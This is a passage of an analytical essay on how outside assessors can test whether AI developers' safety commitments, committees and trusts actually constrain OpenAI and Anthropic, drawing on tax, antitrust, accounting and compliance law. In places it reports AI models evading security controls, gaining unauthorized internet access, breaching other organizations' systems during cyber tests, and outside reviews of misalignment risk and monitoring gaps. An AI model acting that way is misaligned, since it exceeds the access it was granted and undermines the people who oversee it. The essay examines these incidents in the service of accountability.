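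But the second part of the tax test can't be copied unchanged. A business reason helps a taxpayer because it shows that the transaction had a purpose besides tax, but it weakens the case that a safety framework constrained a developer. If a developer added a safeguard because customers would pay for it, the framework did not cause the safeguard, even if the safeguard is excellent.

A company that delays a model only because it fears a fine is still constrained by the rule that imposes it. Constraint therefore depends on whether the developer's conduct changed, and purpose is mostly evidence of what caused the change. Purpose matters more when a developer designed an arrangement to defeat its own promise, much as Gonzalez Rogers found Apple had done to defeat her order. That intent makes the breach more serious and suggests that the developer would do it again.

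### Scores for the White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

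A zero here means that outsiders had no evidence that the company kept its promise, not that it left its weights unprotected. Stolen weights would cost a company a great deal of money, so it has strong reasons to guard them and some reason not to publish how. Wang and her colleagues drew much the same lesson about evidence, recommending that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

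High scores are also hard to read as evidence that the promises changed what companies did. One promise was to have both staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous behavior before release. OpenAI had already hired outside experts to do this with GPT-4, which it released four months before making the promise, so it could score well by continuing what it was already doing.

The study was not meant to measure what the promises caused. To do that, an assessor could apply the same rubric to the companies as they were in June 2023, just before the first promises, and to similar companies that never signed. Even that comparison would probably overstate the commitments' effect, since the companies most willing to sign may have been the ones that already took safety most seriously.

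### Commitments that have never been triggered

Past conduct is little evidence of whether a promise is real if the promise has never come into play, as with OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level. Frank Lyon's mortgage liability was similarly untested, since Lyon never had to cover the bank's rent. The Court still treated the liability as real because Lyon would have had to pay if the bank had defaulted. Knetsch's debt was not real, since he could give up the bonds and owe nothing more.

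An assessor can also ask whether a promise to halt changes anything. The promise resembles Knetsch's loan if the company can cancel it by publishing a new version, and Lyon's mortgage if it would be hard to withdraw, for example because it is also in a contract with a large customer or because an outside body has to approve the change. Preparation is also evidence, since a company that expects to keep its promise would probably decide in advance who can order a halt and which computers would stop, and estimate the lost revenue.

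Such a promise can also affect conduct before anything triggers it, and not always for the better. Before any model had crossed Anthropic's higher thresholds, they were already creating the pressure that Karnofsky described.

### Safeguards the developer wanted anyway

Security for model weights is the clearest example of a safeguard that a developer would want even without a commitment. The commitment's effect is only the security it adds beyond what the developer would have chosen in its own interest. If a developer would have spent $50 million to keep its weights from competitors, but spent $80 million because its framework also required protection against criminal groups, the framework accounts for $30 million.

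That calculation is valid only while the developer's interests stay the same. The developer might later decide to publish a model's weights, or find that a safeguard irritates paying customers. A commitment that required no change when it was made could then start to constrain the developer. Until then, the assessor should report that the safeguard exists and that the commitment has not been shown to cause it.

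### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is unusually hard to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described Anthropic's recent safety measures as "voluntary and unilateral". The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

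*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the delay among several measures. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Whenever it trains a model more advanced than existing ones, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to make later models more capable.

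These measures look like real sacrifices. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Moving senior researchers is also hard to fake, since it slows other projects and many employees would know if it hadn't happened.

Skeptics have some grounds for doubting that the pause changed anything. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim made so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company's stock market debut, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*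 (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but the rise does not suggest that investors expected the delay to be expensive.

Anthropic's internal records could settle much of this. The assessor would want the training schedule as it stood before the decision, to see whether training could have started in November. Logs from the computing clusters would show what the chips were used for in the meantime. If the chips ran work that Anthropic had already planned for those weeks, the delay set the company back by much less than six weeks.

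Even a costly delay would not show that Anthropic's published policy constrained the company. In February it had dropped its commitment to pause, and no other published rule required it to wait. One possible link to the policy is that, as Constantin notes, Anthropic had said a few weeks before the delay that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, but the paragraph in which Amodei explains the delay doesn't mention the threshold. On the public evidence, the company's leaders chose to delay the model and could have chosen otherwise.

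By contrast, an incident prompted each of OpenAI's recent delays. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). An assessor should therefore credit OpenAI's framework for a delay only if the framework required it.

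Some observers give Anthropic credit but want rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Outsiders can learn something from a voluntary delay about the people who ordered it, but they can't rely on those people to do the same next time.

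### How much six weeks changes

A delay can be expensive for a company and still make little difference to the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued the rest of its research.

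The 14-day waiting period may matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
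| 14-day wait for each new frontier model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new frontier model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new frontier model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

These figures are very uncertain, and both sets of estimates come from the same model, so neither confirms the other. Lifland also assumes that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

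The estimates also leave out what Anthropic said the six weeks were for. If the company uses that time to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk without postponing any capability for long. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An assessor can test that commitment if Anthropic wrote down its standard for progress before it knew whether it would meet it.

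## Who holds the power to stop a release

Anthropic's chief executive announced the six-week delay himself, but a safety body matters when executives want to release a model and someone else thinks they shouldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both formally have such a body, and an assessor must find out whether its members could stop a release in practice. Courts and accountants have faced a similar problem when a company's legal structure hid who controlled it.

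### One decision-maker or several

The leading antitrust case began with Regal, a steel-tubing business that was an unincorporated division of another company until Copperweld bought it in 1972 and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, according to LexPlug's *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp*. David Grohne, who had run Regal, started a competing company. Copperweld warned other businesses about dealing with Grohne's company, and one supplier backed out of selling it a tubing mill. Grohne's company sued Copperweld and Regal for conspiring to restrain trade, and a jury found in its favor.

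In *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the jury's verdict. A conspiracy needs at least two parties, and the Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one. Regal could not have conspired with Copperweld if it had stayed a division, and incorporating it had not created a second set of interests. How closely Copperweld supervised Regal did not matter, because Copperweld could take full control whenever it wanted.

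The National Football League later tried to use this rule. Each team has its own owner, but in 1963 the teams formed a joint company to license their logos, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010) explains. In 2000 the teams let the company grant exclusive licenses, and it chose Reebok to make hats. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its license, sued. The teams replied that they and the joint company were a single entity, which could not conspire with itself.

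In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the teams were still separate economic actors when they licensed their logos through a joint company. The test, as quoted in Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court holds in NFL case*, was whether the agreement joined "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". Each team still owned its logo and could have competed to license it, so the joint company was only a way for the owners to make decisions together. The Court did not decide whether the exclusive license was illegal.

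An assessor of AI safety would use these cases in reverse, because a company accused of conspiracy wants the court to treat it as one actor, while a developer that relies on its independent safety committee wants the assessor to treat itself and the committee as two.

### Enron and the 3 percent rule

In the 1990s the energy company Enron moved assets and debts into special-purpose entities, which are separate companies set up for a narrow task. Under accounting guidance at the time, a company could leave such an entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the entity, contributed equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and was at risk of losing that money.

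Suppose a company sets up an entity, which then buys $100 million of the company's assets. An outside investor contributes $3 million, and a bank lends the other $97 million, which the company guarantees. The assets then lose $20 million in value.

| Party | Contribution | Share of the $20 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investor | $3 million in equity | $3 million |
| Bank | $97 million loan | Nothing, because of the guarantee |
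| Company | Guarantee of the loan | $17 million |

The company bears 85 percent of the loss, but its balance sheet shows neither the assets nor the $97 million debt.

Enron did not always meet even this low standard. In 1997 it needed about $11.5 million of outside equity for an entity called Chewco. Barclays lent nearly all of that money and required $6.6 million in cash as security, so more than half of the supposed equity was not at risk. An Enron employee managed Chewco. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, adding more than $500 million to its reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

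American accounting rules now rely much less on a fixed percentage. Since 2010, a company has had to include such an entity in its accounts if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's performance and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant. The power counts even if the company doesn't use it. Outsiders' right to dismiss the company as manager normally matters only when one of them can exercise it alone.

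To decide who controls an entity, accountants look for a party that has both power over it and exposure to its financial losses. A safety veto works better when its holder has no such exposure, because people who would lose money by stopping a release have a reason to allow it.

### Questions for a safety body

These cases suggest four questions about a safety body.

| Question | Answer that should worry an assessor |
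|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its members? | The executives whose decisions they review |
| What must it be told, and when? | Whatever executives choose to send, shortly before launch |
| Can it stop a release, has it ever done so, and can anyone overrule it? | It can only advise, or the company's board can reverse its decision |
| Who bears the cost if it says no? | Its own members, through shares, fees or hopes of a job |

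### OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee

Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has belonged to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls this company, although its stake was about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

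Only the OpenAI Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. When OpenAI restructured, every other Foundation director sat on it, including the committee's three other members. The Foundation could therefore replace the company's directors only if most of its own directors voted to replace themselves on the company's board.

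This overlap suggests a single decision-maker under the reasoning in *Copperweld*, though the Court limited that ruling to wholly owned subsidiaries. OpenAI could answer that American courts generally presume people who sit on two boards can act for each in turn. OpenAI also agreed to train these directors every year on their separate duties.

The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring a second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board by late October 2026. In July OpenAI instead named two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards, as *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) and other sources report. Both banks are also significant OpenAI customers, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the original restructuring plan.

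In September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He warned at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, mentions no seat on the company's board. If Christiano has none, the appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's version calls for a "current" Foundation director, which could mean someone who was already serving in 2025. Christiano fits the purpose of the condition better than a long-serving director who gave up a seat on the company's board.

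A minimum number of separate directors has the same weakness as Enron's 3 percent rule, since a company can meet it without making the body independent. The assessor should also ask how many committee votes it takes to stop a release, and whether directors who sit on both boards can outvote the rest.

#### What the committee must be told

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive all the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything further they receive about safety and security. These are strong rights, but he has no express right to hear about a problem that staff never report to the directors.

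Before the July breach of Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. They resumed cyber tests on July 7, after the agents crashed an internal server. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about either decision. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but the committee's members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff.

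#### What the committee can stop

The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract that OpenAI has not published also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. California's memorandum calls this right "consistent with current practice", so the 2025 terms mainly preserved a power the committee already had and made it harder to remove.

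The contract's wording matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, so a power limited to releases would not have prevented the attack. The committee also oversees "model development", which may let it stop a test or a training run, but outsiders can't confirm that without seeing the contract.

The Foundation's board could probably overrule the committee by changing the committee's members or powers. It must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. California could still go to court if OpenAI broke the agreement, and the state has named the Foundation as a defendant in a separate lawsuit.

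People without a vote may also be able to overrule a board. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees could have taken much of OpenAI's business with them, as in the hiring-and-licensing deals. A safety committee would face the same threat if it blocked a model that most of the staff wanted to release, although the 2023 dispute was not about stopping a particular release.

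#### Who pays for a refusal

By September 2026, the Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion. If stopping a release reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it had planned to spend in a year. The 2025 terms address this conflict by requiring the company's directors, in safety and security matters, to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. But OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides what counts as a safety or security matter, according to Not For Private Gain. A director who classifies a launch date as a commercial question could still consider profit.

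#### How the committee has used its power

The best public evidence of the committee's power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had often caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had resisted when it used its authority. His testimony suggests that the committee is more than a formality. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays mattered much to the company.

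At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described a smaller role for the nonprofit. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark is weak evidence that the nonprofit has given up oversight.

In September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont does not mention the committee. An assessor shouldn't credit the committee with this delay unless internal records show that it asked for a delay or that staff expected it to ask for one.

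### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influence releases mainly by choosing directors. The trust holds Class T stock, a special class with no economic value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its public offering, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders was to receive 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

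If management wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, the trustees could try to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. Replacing directors could easily take longer than the few days between a final safety report and a launch. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but the cover page of the registration statement describes only the trust's power over directors.

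The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. In early October 2026, it had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust had a majority only if the empty seat was counted, as it is in the registration statement, which refers to a majority of the board's "authorized members".

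#### The trustees and their interests

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, so neither shareholders nor executives appoint them. They own no shares in Anthropic, so a delay doesn't directly cost them money. In this respect, the trust separates power from financial loss better than OpenAI's Foundation does.

A trustee may still hope for a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). This does not show that Cuéllar favored the company as a trustee. An assessor could check when job talks began and which trust decisions Cuéllar took part in afterward. Anthropic could reduce the concern by making trustees wait a year or two before joining the company.

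The trust's control has also loosened another check on management, because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, owe their seats to the trust.

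The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and since April they have been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic must tell them about a dangerous test result before a release, or how quickly.

#### How the trust can lose its powers

Anthropic can't convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent, according to loops. But the trust operates under an agreement that Anthropic has not published. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented them as a precaution for an experimental trust.

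According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one of two routes to such a change before November 2025 required 75 percent of certain votes. The current threshold is not public. If a 75 percent rule still applied and counted the founders' new votes, the founders could block any change, or make one with about half the remaining votes. The trust would then be independent of outside investors but less secure against the founders and investors acting together. An assessor would need to see the current agreement to know whether this is possible.

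The trust has used its power to elect directors. It also appointed three new trustees in 2026: Cuéllar in January, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in July (Anthropic, 2026), and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs in October. No public record shows it removing a director or stopping a release, and its part, if any, in November's six-week delay is unknown.

### A veto that nobody uses

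A safety body can have a large effect without ever refusing a release. If staff expect the committee to reject a model with weak safeguards, they will improve the safeguards before asking for approval, or never ask. The most effective committee might therefore have the fewest refusals on record. *Copperweld* and the accounting rules support part of this argument, since both count power even when it isn't used. Kolter's testimony supports it too, because questions from his committee delayed models without a formal request.

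A release committee that goes a year without refusing a release may be strong, or it may approve everything. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a committee is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one might go a year without a refusal 60 percent of the time, and a weak one 95 percent of the time. After a year without refusals, the chance that the committee is strong falls from 50 to 39 percent.

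The assessor then finds messages in which staff postponed a launch because they expected the committee to object. If such messages turn up at half of the companies with strong committees but only 5 percent of those with weak ones, the chance that this committee is strong rises to 86 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why an assessor should spend more effort on internal records than on counting refusals.

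The most useful records would come from before the committee's review. Earlier launch plans could show that staff added a test or withdrew a model because they expected an objection. The dates on the records would show whether members received the evidence while the company could still change its plans. It would also help to know whether executives had ever accepted an expensive delay they had argued against. At OpenAI, an assessor could start with the two delays Kolter described. At Anthropic, they could look for a release that executives changed after trustees, or the directors they elected, raised concerns.

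## Telling a working safety program from a paper one

A developer can have a demanding framework and a committee with real powers, and its staff may still work around both. American prosecutors face a similar problem when they investigate a company, because a good compliance program can earn it a lower fine or help it avoid charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions to ask:

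1. Is the program well designed?
2. Is the company applying it earnestly and in good faith, with enough resources and authority for it to work?
3. Does it work in practice?

On the first question, Utah State University's *US DOJ Evaluation "Hallmarks Summary"* explains that a program should be designed to detect the misconduct most likely in the company's line of business. An AI developer that tests thoroughly for offensive language but barely for help with weapons would do badly on this question. The Department of Justice's 2020 edition also asks whether managers enforce the program or are "tacitly encouraging or pressuring employees to engage in misconduct". Executives can create this pressure by setting a launch date that leaves no time for the promised tests.

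Auditors similarly distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch a problem when people follow it. It operates effectively if people with the necessary authority and skill do follow it.

Suppose a developer requires two managers to approve every download of its model weights. The design is sound if the system blocks any download without both approvals. To test whether the control works in practice, an auditor might pick 40 downloads from the past year and look for the approvals. But a control that fails 2 percent of the time would pass this test about 45 percent of the time. One stolen copy could cause serious harm, so the auditor should check every download.

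### Why accepted practice is not a complete defense

A developer may answer that it followed industry practice. Three accountants made a similar argument in *United States v. Simon* (1969), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. They had certified the 1962 accounts of Continental Vending Machine Corporation, whose president, Harold Roth, was taking money out of the company to finance his stock market dealings. Continental lent money to an affiliate called Valley, which lent about the same amount to Roth. By September 1962, Valley owed Continental $3.5 million, which it could not repay because Roth could not repay Valley.

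Roth and his family then pledged securities as collateral, and the accountants treated the debt as good. In their note to the accounts, they mentioned "certain marketable securities" but did not disclose that the money had gone to Roth or that about 80 percent of the securities were Continental's own shares and convertible debt, which would lose value just when Continental got into trouble. The accountants valued the collateral at nearly $3 million on February 15, 1963. Ten days later it was worth $395,000, and Continental soon went bankrupt.

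Eight leading accountants testified that, apart from one error, the note was consistent with accepted accounting principles. The defendants asked the judge to tell the jury it could convict only if they had departed from those principles. The judge refused, and the Second Circuit upheld the convictions. It held that evidence of accepted practice "may be highly persuasive, but it is not conclusive". The usual principles applied to accountants who had no reason to doubt the honesty of a company's managers, but these accountants knew what Roth had done.

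Under the ruling, prosecutors still had to prove that the accountants knew the accounts were misleading. Because the defense experts had relied on professional judgment rather than a specific rule, a company that followed a specific rule would have a stronger defense.

A developer that ran the same tests as its rivals has some evidence that its testing was reasonable. That evidence is much weaker if its staff knew that the tests missed a dangerous ability. The assessor should ask both which tests the staff ran and what they knew on the day of release.

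### Research on cosmetic compliance

Companies can get legal credit for compliance programs that achieve little. In many fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal program. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec reviewed research on these programs and found little evidence that they reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't. She argued that courts and agencies can't easily tell which programs work, so companies have a reason to build ones that merely look good.

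These findings are hard to interpret because a good program may uncover more violations, and companies with the most violations may build the largest programs. Either could make an effective program look useless.

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues analyzed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned structures such as complaint procedures, and whether judges treated a structure's existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking if it worked. This deference became more common over time. The study did not measure discrimination, so it can't show that the structures failed. But it suggests that a practice companies invented can become the legal standard before anyone has tested it. The same could happen in AI safety law, since SB 53 turned developers' own frameworks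 into a legal duty.

Some structures do seem to help. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity programs increased the share of women and Black people in management. Training had little effect. Making a particular person or committee responsible for results had the broadest effect and made other programs work better. For an AI developer, this suggests checking who is personally responsible for each safeguard and what that person can do if the safeguard fails.

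### What to ask for

The assessor should ask for the records below in roughly this order. A developer could stage any of them, but doing so would usually leave traces elsewhere in the company.

| Evidence | How a developer could stage it | How the staging might show |
|---|---|---|
| Dated decision records | Write the risk memo after executives have already decided to launch | Customers had a firm launch date before the first draft existed |
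| Evaluation logs | Run many tests and report the favorable ones | The logs contain runs that are missing from the published report |
| Exceptions granted | Approve them verbally, or reinterpret the rule so that none is needed | Some releases did not follow the rule, but no one recorded an exception |
| Staffing and computing budget | Relabel ordinary research as safety work | The same people do the same work under a new team name |
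| Incident records | Search narrowly, or record a serious incident as a technical fault | System logs and staff messages describe incidents that are not on the list |
| Access for outsiders | Let them see only documents the company has selected | They could not choose their own samples or interview staff alone |
| Protected whistleblowers | Open a hotline but discourage people from using it | Staff complain elsewhere, or exit agreements forbid criticism |

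For the first two, the assessor should choose which releases to examine and ask for drafts as well as final memos. Files that show no disagreement deserve closer scrutiny, since people who take a risk seriously usually disagree about it at some point. Missing files don't prove that a program is just for show, because small teams in a hurry often keep poor records.

The list of exceptions is most useful when the assessor compares it with what happened. Suppose a framework requires five days between the final test report and a launch. If 4 of 20 launches came sooner and the list shows one exception, staff broke the rule three times without approval. Reinterpreting a rule is harder to spot. Under OpenAI's reading of its safeguards table, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex needed no exception.

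#### Staff and computing power

Budgets show how much a company will give up for safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more. Records of computing use would have shown the shortfall within months.

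Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. This is one former employee's opinion, but an assessor can check it by asking which requests from safety teams the company refused and how it used the money or chips instead.

#### Incident records

A company can miss serious incidents without trying to hide them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

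According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An outside request exposed the gap in the company's own search, so an assessor should ask what a search covered before relying on its result.

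How the company describes an incident matters too. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from the letter, and that Amodei accepted it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there.

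Anthropic has also disclosed less visible failures. It found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse and revised an earlier risk rating as a result, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses from the same risk report, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company staging its records would probably have left these failures out, so the disclosures are evidence of honest reporting, but also that its safeguards had failed, in one case for most of a year before anyone noticed.

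#### Whistleblowers

Staff can tell an assessor which records are missing. SB 53 protects some staff from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team may have less protection.

The assessor should read employment and exit agreements as well as the whistleblower policy. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A whistleblower hotline would have been little use to people who expected to lose much of their savings if they later spoke publicly. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

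### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR more access than most companies give outsiders, and METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

METR's next review was harsher. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) objected in May that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, and agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model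 had automated any key field.

Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

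A low risk rating is little evidence that a safety program works, because a model that can't do much damage poses little risk even if the program does nothing. The rating could also change quickly as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions at its request. METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive nonpublic data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

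On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses they publish, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators like these to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR brought in expertise but added another tie.

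Gyges is right that METR has less authority than a government bank supervisor, because Anthropic could stop working with METR, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The criticism of METR's independence fits less well with its reviews, which repeatedly found fault with Anthropic's evidence. An assessor can rely on METR's published findings more than on Anthropic's own account, but should not assume that METR can stop Anthropic from doing anything. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI then extended that monitoring.

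### Models that recognize tests

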